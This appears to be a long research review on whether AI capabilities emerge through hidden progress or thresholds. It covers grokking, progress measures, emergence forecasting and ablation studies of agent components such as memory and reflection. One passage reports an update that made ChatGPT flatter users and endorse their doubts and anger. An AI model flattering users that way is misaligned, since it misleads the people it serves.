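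A direct test of the threshold view would keep model size fixed and vary the number of components. Researchers could build versions of a ten-component agent with six, seven, eight and nine components, train each several times, and score every step of a task as well as the final result. If the step scores rose while the final score stayed at zero, the threshold would lie in how steps combine into a completed task, and the team could use the step scores to judge new components. If the step scores also stayed at zero until the tenth component was added, Goertzel and Wigmore would have the kind of example that studies of model size cannot provide.

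## Whether internal measurements reveal progress before performance rises

Even if an unfinished system keeps scoring zero on every test, including tests of single steps, engineers can still measure its internal workings. They need a progress measure, a quantity that changes steadily before outward performance does. Researchers first found such measures in small networks, on problems simple enough to understand completely.

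### A task on which partial knowledge earns nothing

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of a few hidden bits. For example, each input might be a row of 30 random bits, and the right answer is 1 if an odd number of three particular bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn which three bits matter.

As with the light controlled by three switches, knowing two of the bits gives no information about the answer. A network that has identified two of them still gets only half the answers right, and a smoother score would not show its progress. The task is therefore a small example of what the threshold view describes, in which performance doesn't rise until all the required pieces of knowledge are present.

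During training, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes progress during the flat period. Each training step changes the weights a little, and on average it changes those attached to the three relevant bits slightly more than the rest. The difference is too small to notice in one step, but it accumulates, and eventually the network can compute the parity. If training were instead searching at random among the 4,060 possible trios of 30 bits, a network that had trained for 10,000 steps without success would be no closer than a new one.

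Anyone who knows the three bits can watch this by tracking the weights on them. Barak and colleagues also found a measure that does not require knowing the bits, based on how far the weights have moved since training began. They note that some progress measures are trivial. A count of training steps, for instance, rises before every jump but cannot be used to predict whether one is coming. Movement of the weights is more informative, but weights can also move for reasons unrelated to the task.

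### Addition on a circle

A second experiment showed what was forming inside a network while its scores were not improving. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 + 50, the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

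Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock with 113 hours, and adds them by turning. A full turn brings the hand back to the same place, so the remainder takes care of itself. The calculation has three steps:

- The network converts each input a into the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It does the same for b.
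- It combines them using identities from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998. The network added the results from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and that wrong answer scores about 1.4. Removing any one of the five from the network's output greatly increased its loss, while removing everything except these five reduced the loss by 70%.

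The researchers used these two kinds of removal to define their progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the circular method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network shifts from memorised answers to the circular method.

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
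|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on new ones | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on new pairs | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was building a method that would solve almost every problem, but neither of its ordinary losses changed. The memorised answers hid the method's effect until cleanup, when they were removed by weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking a network's weights. The generator in the investing agent similarly hid the value of another component, knowledge of the market's true state. Restricted loss reveals the hidden component by removing nearly everything else.

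### Many small jumps in a smooth total

Both of these networks had one thing to learn. A language model has to learn a great many, and a jump in one of them may disappear in the average. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this is why overall loss falls so smoothly. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given piece or not. Networks learn the most useful pieces first, and the frequency with which text calls for the kth piece follows a power law:

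pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant. If each piece reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the loss that remains after a network has learned n pieces comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

Lₙ − L∞ ∝ n^−α

where Lₙ is the loss after n pieces and L∞ is the loss after all of them. This is a smooth curve, although every step along it is a jump. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with the size of the network at the same rate.

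To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity problems at once, each depending on three bits out of 100, with some problems much more common than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In six models from the Pythia family, which have between 19 million and a few billion parameters, α was about 0.083, so doubling a model's size reduced its loss by only about 6%. The loss on some individual tokens dropped suddenly at a particular size, as the theory predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens requires several pieces of knowledge. But pieces that networks learn gradually would produce the same curves. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in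 the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks do learn the pieces gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete pieces, but finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls as training continues.

If the model is even roughly right, average loss is a poor way to judge a component that teaches something rare. With α at 0.083, predicting text requires the thousandth piece about 1,800 times less often than the first. A new training method could teach a network that piece perfectly and hardly change its average loss.

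The theory is less useful for components that depend on one another. It assumes that each component improves performance on its own examples as soon as the network learns it, which is close to the gradualist view. In Goertzel and Wigmore's ten-component mind, the first six components would improve performance on almost no examples, so there would be few small jumps to add up.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding sudden changes in loss that the average hides. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension for each weight. POLCA selects directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply and estimates how much the network's movement in each direction changed the loss on each example. It then groups examples whose loss changed at about the same time because of movement in the same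 direction. The researchers assume that these examples depend on the same skill.

The researchers tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of a sum require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered each digit's position but not the skill of carrying. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one, compared with 97% when the researchers used POLCA. About 36% of the POLCA groups also had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

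The comparison slightly favors POLCA, which regroups the examples for each direction and so has more chances to produce one very pure group. But chance is unlikely to explain the result, because one of POLCA's two leading directions already produced a group in which 90% of the digits involved a carry.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Of the 26 directions Kangaslahti and colleagues kept, 22 had at least one group that fit a simple grammatical label. The method needs a lot of computation and very frequent snapshots of the network (every 20 training steps in the addition experiment), and nobody has shown that it works on large models.

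### Supplying the missing piece

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of a jump in performance. They focused on attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each attention head draws on. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random weights.

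In one task, the model sees a list of numbers, then the same list without its last number, which it has to supply. At each of the two largest sizes, the model learned this in all ten runs, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at very different times in different runs, although larger models tended to acquire it earlier. The probability the model gave to the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between one saved snapshot and the next, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the cause of the abrupt change.

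The researchers then took the last snapshot without the ability and the first one with it. They ran the same text through both, and replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier snapshot with the same head's pattern from the later one. After trying every head, they selected the 16 that had raised the probability of the correct answer most, and replaced all 16 patterns together. This closed most of the gap between the snapshots without changing any of the earlier one's weights. It also worked for three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

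The earlier snapshot scored close to zero because it lacked a few attention patterns, but it must already have contained nearly everything else it needed. The list task required at least two of the missing patterns, one in which a head attends to the previous token and one in which a head finds the item to copy. This is good evidence that the kind of threshold Goertzel and Wigmore describe occurs in real networks, at least for simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. It also supports the attribution view, because supplying the missing patterns showed that the other parts were already in place.

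The 16 heads are not an entirely fixed module. Baherwani and colleagues chose them for their effect on a single example. When they repeated the search with other copying examples in the largest model, two searches shared on average 23% of all the heads that either had selected, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one of the seven runs they compared, the overlap was only 7%.

They also built tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern in advance. One was a set of 16 parity problems, each depending on a few bits from the same set of 16. With three relevant bits per problem, a small transformer learned the problems one at a time, and its overall loss fell in stages. With eight, it made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the relevant bits, it learned the eight-bit version in under 1,000 steps, so the hard part was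 finding those bits rather than computing their parity.

A team could run a similar test on an agent by giving it the right stored fact at the right moment. If the agent then completes its task, it lacks retrieval. If it still fails, the team should look for other causes before attributing the failure to memory.

These experiments gave no early warning, however. In the parity task, two heads narrowed their attention to the relevant bits during the same short stretch of training when the loss fell. The weights may have been drifting in the right direction before that, as they did in Barak's networks, but the attention patterns did not show it.

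For other abilities, the internal change comes some time before the outward one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a language model in which attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before the model improved on a grammar test. Suppressing this structure delayed the improvement, which suggests that the structure helped cause it. The survey also describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences and together produced a sharp rise in performance.

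### Recognising progress before the outcome

Someone watching the addition network at epoch 5,000 could not have calculated its restricted loss, because the calculation requires the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analyzing the finished network. Networks with other random starting weights settle on other frequencies, so the list from one run cannot simply be reused in the next. The researchers also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which did not require knowing the frequencies in advance. This measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the loss on new pairs was already dropping. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly in the preceding phase, and anyone could have calculated it at the time, but nobody would have had a reason to interpret smaller weights as progress in addition.

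Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. Their measures show that a network can make real progress while its scores are flat, but a developer who sees flat scores cannot use them to tell whether there is hidden progress. A large network also has so many internal quantities that some will have risen before almost any jump, and a researcher who searches after the fact will find one. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal measurements give early warning is retrospective in this way.

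The newer methods avoid the problem to different degrees, but both explain a jump in performance after it has happened. POLCA can be used without naming a skill or understanding a mechanism beforehand, but Kangaslahti and colleagues applied it to complete training runs and used the whole run to decide which directions to keep. Baherwani and colleagues' transplants require attention patterns from a snapshot that already has the ability, and their parity experiment required the correct pattern from the start.

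Probes can reveal progress during training before performance rises. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read particular information from a network's internal activity. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that on all eight tasks it tested, a probe could extract the correct output before the model could produce it. Researchers need the right answers to train the probe, but they don't need to know how the network will eventually solve the task. However, the probe does some learning of its own, so its success shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the network can use it.

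Setting the standard of success in advance also prevents researchers from fitting it to their results. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), the researchers set a threshold of 89.5 for an internal signal before testing, which was meant to rule out other explanations. The signal reached 93.25 when the model was still answering only 2.5% of new questions that required combining two facts. This is stronger evidence than a signal picked out afterwards, but the researchers interpret it narrowly, and passing the threshold does not show whether or when the answers will improve.

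*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) goes furthest, treating early warning like weather forecasting, in which a forecaster must name a time, give a margin of error and be scored. It forecasts individual training runs, and the researchers froze the method before testing it blind. They also created 18 runs in which the ability could never appear, by removing the necessary training data or changing the network's design. The method raised no false alarms in these runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none in 18 runs.

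Of the signals the paper compares, only one, based on the circuit behind the ability, gave an early warning. Researchers presumably have to know which circuit to watch, and they usually learn this from earlier networks that acquired the ability. The signal would therefore help a developer training another model of a familiar kind, but it would help much less with an ability that no system has ever had, which is the case that matters most to people who believe in thresholds.

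One forecasting method requires no internal measurements. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers gave small models extra training on a target task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By tracking how this shift depended on the amount of extra training, the researchers could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

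The team with the memory module has an advantage over someone studying a network that nobody designed. It knows what the memory is for, so it can choose a progress measure, such as the rate of correct retrieval, before writing any code. It can also build a control agent whose memory returns facts from the wrong errand. If the planner chooses no better with the real memory than with the scrambled one, good retrieval is not yet helping the agent. The hindsight problem would remain for mechanisms like those Loosemore expects, because even the designers do not understand their purpose and nobody could say beforehand what they should be doing.

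## When a component helps on one measure and harms on another

Once the team with the memory module has a working planner, it may find that the memory raises the agent's score on one set of tasks and lowers it on another. Ming Liu, a data scientist at Amazon, got several results like this from an experiment that tested every combination of five components.

### All 32 versions of an agent

In the experiment, which Liu published in May 2026 as *More Is Not Always Better*, each component was a short block of instructions in a language model's prompt:

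- Planning told the model to plan how it would gather information before each action.
- Tool use gave it commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- Memory told it to keep track of the facts it had confirmed and those it still needed.
- Structured reasoning told it to set out its evidence, what was missing and its next step.
- Reflection told it to ask after each result whether it was getting closer to an answer.

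Liu ran all 32 combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers depend on facts from several articles. Its score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and its score is the fraction of answers that are exactly right. The agents could take at most four steps per question. These are the components' Shapley values, the average amounts they add over every order of assembly:

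| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

All of these values come from a single seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Tool use has by far the highest value on both benchmarks, partly because agents without it had no command for submitting an answer. Planning lowers the score on both. Memory slightly lowers the score on HotpotQA and slightly raises it on GSM8K, while reflection adds almost nothing on one benchmark and a good deal on the other.

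On GSM8K, an agent with only tool use solved 22 of the 100 problems. Adding reflection raised this to 33, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43. With memory added, the score was 42, but adding planning, the fifth and last component, lowered it to 24. Luck would not usually produce a difference of 18 problems out of 100, although the result rests on one seed. On HotpotQA, removing planning from the full agent made almost no difference to accuracy (0.210 to 0.213).

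On GSM8K, testing one component at a time would have worked. Adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy by 11 points, and the best addition after that brings it to 0.43, the highest score of all. These scores contradict the paper's own claim that a team that began with tool use and kept adding the best next component would stop immediately because every addition would lower accuracy.

### What happens to the sign flips after ten runs

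On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's score by the same amount. Reflection's effect seems to depend on the model, but Liu ran the 70B agents with only one seed and 100 questions. Liu also reports ten-seed averages for some of the 8B agents, which make it possible to check reflection's effect in five settings.

| Components already present | 8B, one seed | 8B, ten seeds | 70B, one seed |
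|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | −0.072 | −0.040 | +0.072 |
| Tool use, memory | +0.024 | −0.034 | +0.019 |
| Tool use, structured reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 | +0.050 |
| Tool use, structured reasoning, planning | +0.107 | −0.011 | +0.054 |
| All four others | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.057 |

With one seed, reflection's effect at 8B ranges from clearly harmful to very helpful. With ten seeds, it no longer clearly helps in any setting. It lowers performance by about 0.04 in the two settings without structured reasoning and makes almost no difference in the three settings with it, so its effect still seems to depend on the other components.

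The results for memory change even more. Adding memory to tool use lowers the score by 0.104 with one seed, but by only 0.006 over ten seeds. In the full agent, memory's effect changes from −0.044 with one seed to +0.007 over ten. A team with only the one-seed results would have had good reason to remove memory, and couldn't have known that those results were mostly due to chance.

The 70B column may be no more reliable. Even if its figures are exactly right, whether reflection helps overall depends on how its effects are averaged. Reflection raised the 70B model's score in seven of the eight combinations that included tool use, and lowered it only in the full agent. Yet its Shapley value is −0.001, because the formula gives a fifth of the total weight to the case where every other component is present and another fifth to the case where none is. A plain average of its effect over the 16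 possible combinations of the other components is +0.017.

One of Liu's conclusions is well supported for the 8B model on HotpotQA. Tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten seeds, against 0.177 for the full agent. Liu also reports ten-seed averages for ten agents that combined tool use with at least one other component. All ten scored below 0.233, six of them by more than chance would usually explain.

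The broader conclusion is weaker. Liu found that in all six pairings of model and benchmark, some smaller agent did at least as well as the full one. But this compares the best of many scores with a single score. If 15 agents were equally good and their scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, roughly the spread between seeds at 8B, the highest score would be about 0.07 too high on average. The best 70B agent beat the full one by 0.069. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the eight agents Liu tried all scored within 0.003 of one another.

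Other researchers have found that the full agent does best. In *Harness^2* (2026), the full agent beat every version with a group of components removed, in all three kinds of work tested. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), removing memory lowered the average score from 83.09 to 77.34. *Harness^2* improved its agent with all the parts in place before removing any, so the remaining parts may have come to rely on the missing ones. Liu, by contrast, wrote each block of instructions separately and simply put them together.

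The wording of the blocks also matters. Liu tried three versions with the same meaning, and tool use alone beat the full agent in all three. But the ranking of the six agents tested changed considerably between versions, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.49. A bad result for "planning" may therefore be due to the wording of one 295-character paragraph about planning.

### Why a 92% fit says little about the smaller components

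Liu fitted an additive model, which gives each component one fixed effect whatever else is present, to the 8B model's 32 HotpotQA scores. The additive model explains 92% of the variation between the scores, and Liu concludes that engineers can judge components independently. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu says that no ranking of components can be reliable in general, because whether a component helps depends on which others are already present.

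Tool use alone accounts for about 86 of the 92 percentage points of variation that the model explains. Agents with it averaged 0.204, and agents without it averaged 0.043. The average effect of planning adds nearly 4 points, memory about 1, structured reasoning half a point and reflection a tenth of a point. The model could have the sign of reflection's effect wrong and still explain 91% of the variation, so the 92% figure is little help to a team deciding whether to keep reflection.

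An additive model can also fit well when effects are not additive. In the loaf example, yeast and resting time added 6 cm together but nothing separately. An additive model gives each an average effect of 3 cm and still explains two-thirds of the variation in height.

Geneticists know this problem from their long argument about whether genes interact. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, showed that additive models explain most of the variation in many simulated traits even when the genes affect them only through interactions. The additive part is large because the method fits it first and leaves only the remaining variation for interactions to explain. When they instead fitted interactions between randomly chosen pairs of genetic markers first, these explained at least as much of the variation in human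 height as additive effects had. The share of variation assigned to either kind of effect therefore doesn't show that the other is unimportant. Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, measured 11 pairs of gene regions that affect the flowers of a wild plant. They found many interactions but still expected most of the genetic variation to be additive.

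Liu also tried a model with a term for every pair of components. It fitted the 32 scores slightly better but was worse at predicting scores left out of the fit, explaining 75% of their variation compared with 87% for the additive model. This is a good reason to use the additive model for prediction, but it doesn't rule out interactions, since 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate ten of them accurately.

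Liu then looked for cases in which a component added more to a larger agent than to a smaller one contained in it. Of the 20 largest differences, 18 were sign flips. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone but raised it by 0.094 when added to tool use, planning and reflection. None of the 20 was statistically significant after Liu corrected for the number of comparisons, and chance usually exaggerates the largest of 325 differences between one-seed scores. The experiment therefore gives only modest evidence for particular sign flips, though the good additive fit is not evidence against them.

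### Four reasons for a mixed verdict

A component can help on one measure and harm on another for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different test. Checking for noise first makes sense because a difference that disappears when the measurement is repeated needs no other explanation.

| Possible reason | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Run both versions again with new seeds | The difference shrinks or changes direction at random |
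| Dependence on other components | Repeat the comparison with other components or another model | The effect reliably changes with the setting |
| A measure that misses the component's purpose | Count the specific errors that the component should prevent | Those errors fall even though the score does not rise |
| A real trade-off | Use the component more and less often | One ability steadily improves as the other declines |

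Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, showed that much of an apparent loss can be noise. They reanalysed 8,769 runs of coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can open as needed. With skills, 30 of 83 tasks showed statistically significant gains and another 13 had lower average scores, but none of the losses was significant. Eight of the 13 appeared in two separate sets of runs, and four of those eight showed a gain in one set and a loss in the other. The two sets used different models and agent programs, so noise was probably not the only cause of these reversals.

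Some of the harm was real, however. Zhang and Long selected pairings of task and agent in which the skills seemed to lower the score, then checked them on runs they had kept out of the selection. In those runs, the skills still lowered the score by 6.9 percentage points on average, with a margin of error that just excluded zero. With at most three runs per version, they could detect a loss on a particular task only if it was larger than about 24 to 30 points, so they could tell that some skills did harm but not which ones. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which tested 98 skills with four agents on ten requirements per skill, identified four that clearly helped and two that clearly harmed.

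In tests, the effect of a memory component often depends on the rest of the system. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents that earn money by making deliveries in a simulated city, and replaced a simple memory with one that also stores summaries and general lessons. The change raised hourly profit from 0.00 to 2.90 with an untrained model, but lowered it from 5.62 to 4.03 with a model trained on the job by reinforcement learning. With a third model, which had learned the job while writing a summary of its progress every eight actions, profit rose from 5.83 to 7.07. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second model had adapted to a particular kind of input and could not make good use of the extra information, while the third was already used to working from summaries.

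Models can respond in opposite ways to the same instructions. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two methods on eight questions about where competing firms should locate. Making the model commit to its premises early helped GPT-4.1-mini and hurt GPT-5-mini, and making it state its principles before applying them did the reverse. Eight questions is a small sample, but the second contrast is fairly strong because GPT-4.1-mini did worse on all eight. Comparisons between models can still be useful despite such reversals. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) describes one agent program that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result on a set of programming tasks and GPT-4o one of its worst. But in 13 of 15 comparisons of two models run in the same two programs, the same model did better in both programs, and the two exceptions were close.

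Two parts may also be useful only together. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), an agent with a ledger but no file of lessons did no better than the bare model, within noise. An agent with both did better by 0.076 on the tasks used in development and 0.092 on new ones. The part that scores higher by itself may also not be the better one to combine with others. In *Learning from Research* (2026), replacing a skills module that scored 75.4% by itself with one that scored 73.7% raised the combined agent's score from 80.7% to 84.8%. But the modules' separate scores differed by only about one task out of 57, so the two may have been equally good.

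A measure can miss a component's benefit if the tests rarely require that component. Liu's agents took at most four steps, so they had little to remember or plan. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, removing a check that the agent had to pass before finishing did not lower the score on the development tasks. On new tasks, it lowered the score by 0.077, and the share of tasks on which the agent delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%.

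A measure can also overstate the benefit of a component. In one task that Zhang and Long examined, an agent had to find an earthquake and report a distance. Three standard methods identified the same earthquake but gave distances of 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km, and the grader accepted only the middle one. The instructions did not specify a method, but the skill did. Average scores rose from 4% without the skill to 71% with it, partly because the skill supplied a rule that the test left unstated. The format of a test can have a similar effect. Gringras (2026) found that switching safety questions between multiple-choice and open-ended answers changed the measured safety of models by about 5 to 20 percentage points, on average a larger effect than that of the agent programs around them.

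*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) shows how to test a component against its purpose. Before removing anything, the researchers used records from the agent's development to define the error each component should prevent. One component was a check that blocked invalid or premature actions in a simulated science laboratory. When they removed it, 16 tasks fell to the worst possible score. In 12 of them, the action that caused the failure was the one the check had flagged. This is better evidence that the check works than a drop in the average score would be.

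It can be hard to establish that a trade-off between two measures is real. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, studied an agent that plays a version of Battleship, searching for hidden ships with a limited number of shots and questions. When they let a language model revise the agent's approach at uncertain moments, the agent's aim improved slightly, from 0.551 to 0.557, but its win rate fell from 55.6% to 53.7%. They suggest that revisions and questions compete for a limited number of turns, which would be a real trade-off. But the agent lost only one more game out of 54, and in an earlier set of 18 games, the version that used the language model most had both the best aim and the most wins.

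Jung and Son had a similar problem with a form of reflection that used no language model. It improved the agent's aim on some boards and worsened it on others, by as much as 0.14 or 0.15, and the net effect was −0.001. They conclude that reflection works but switches on at the wrong times. They may be right, since they could trace how it won one game. But each version played each board only three times, and their chart draws on lists of the boards with the largest gains and losses, so it would show two separate groups even if most of the differences were luck.

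### Rules for deciding what to keep

The most cautious rule is to keep only components that harm nothing. This rule becomes stricter with every measure a team adds. If a component has no real effect on any of 20 independent measures, and each test has a 5% chance of falsely showing harm, the component has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. A team can decide in advance how large a loss it will accept, but it then needs enough runs to rule out a larger loss.

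The rule also lets through any harm that nobody measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

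Weighting the measures allows a large gain to make up for a small loss, but the decision to keep a component can then depend on the weights. In Liu's results, the Shapley value of tool use is positive and that of planning is negative whatever the weights are. Memory's is positive only if GSM8K counts for more than about 52% of the total, so a team that weights the benchmarks equally would narrowly reject it, while a team that cares slightly more about mathematics would keep it. Goertzel raised the same difficulty for comparing whole systems. In the discussion that followed his essay with Wigmore, other researchers proposed testing AI on many different tasks, perhaps generated by a machine. Goertzel replied that the tasks can be weighted in various ways, and that different systems will win depending on the choice.

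A weighted total can also hide a serious loss on one measure. With equal weights, a component that gains two points on each of nine measures and loses 15 on the tenth comes out ahead, even if the tenth is safety. One remedy is to set a minimum for each measure. An engineer at Anthropic did this in March 2026 for an agent that builds software, and work that fell below any minimum went back for correction. For the other measures, a team can state the range of weights over which its decision would stay the same. In Liu's experiment, the decision about planning would be the same under any weighting.

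A third approach is to judge every component by what the whole system is for. Jung and Son chose the win rate as their main measure before they reported any results, so they could not switch to whichever measure favoured a component. By that standard, the part that planned the agent's shots and questions was by far the most valuable. It raised the win rate from 50% to 74%, although it improved the agent's aim by only 0.017. But final results are often too noisy to measure small effects, as the difference of a single game shows. OpenAI did test its whole updated model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The approach may also give no answer for an unfinished general intelligence. Goertzel and Wigmore compare two-thirds of a general intelligence to two-thirds of a human brain, which may not be much use.

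A team might instead use a component only on the tasks where it helps. The team can easily overestimate the benefit if it uses the same runs to choose those tasks and to measure the gain. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, with or without its memory. If the team runs each version once and keeps whichever did better on each task, the selected runs will have a success rate of 75%. On new runs, the rate will be 50% again. Zhang and Long found this error in rules that skip a skill when the agent already does well without it. On the old runs, such rules seemed to gain 1.7 to 2.8 points. When the researchers shuffled the labels for which runs had used the skill, the rules seemed to gain even more, 3.5 to 6.1 points. The rules produced no significant gain on runs that had played no part in the decisions.

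The last rule is to retest discarded components after the rest of the system has changed. This addresses the main worry behind the threshold view, that a team will discard a part before the others it needs are ready. Kept components need retesting too. The Anthropic engineer had divided the agent's work into short stages, each with its own check, because an earlier model had trouble staying on task during long jobs. With the next model, the stages were no longer necessary, and the check was worth running only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) likewise found that as models become stronger, engineers must add such supports more selectively to avoid disrupting what the models already do correctly.

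Retesting takes a lot of resources and gives useless components more chances to pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes one useless component in twenty, a team that retests fifty of them can expect to bring back two or three. Ten discarded components can also be restored in 1,023 combinations, too many for most teams to try. A team can limit retests by recording, when it discards a component, what change would justify another test. For reflection on the 8B model, a stronger model would justify a retest, but Liu's ten-seed results suggest that adding structured reasoning is unlikely to be enough.

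## Whether small-scale tests predict a component's value at large scale

Retesting every component on the largest model would cost too much, so developers usually try a change on a small model and assume that any benefit carries over. In Liu's results, reflection seemed to hurt an 8B agent and help a 70B one, which suggests that this assumption can fail, although the 70B figures came from single runs. Language model training provides much better evidence, because researchers can measure the same change at many sizes.

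### Gains measured in computation

A better training method usually needs less computation to reach the same performance, and the factor by which it cuts the computation is called its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 300 units of computation to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 100, the gain is 3. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The preferred statistical model assumed that algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate and that performance always responds to scale in the same way. Versions without the second assumption predicted new results almost as well, so the historical data could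 not show whether that assumption was right.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of this progress. They estimated the total gain to be explained at about 22,000-fold. They treated the gain as a function of computation, f(C), instead of a single number. A model trained by the old method with C FLOPs performs as well as one trained by the new method with C/f(C) FLOPs. If f(C) is the same for every C, developers can find it with one small-scale test. If it varies, they need tests at several scales, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains.

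### Separate gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer and replaced one modern part at a time with an older one. They tried several learning rates for each version, then compared how much computation the versions needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss they could all reach.

| Modern part | What the part does | Gain over the older part |
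|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms signals inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps signals at a manageable size | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Decides how to change the weights | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Sets how fast the weights change over time | Under 1.05 |

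These gains are modest, but a small laboratory could measure most of them. Predicting their combined gain is harder. Multiplying the separate gains for everything except the optimiser predicts a total of 3.55, but when the researchers reverted all four parts together, they measured a gain of only 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before transformers. For that comparison, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

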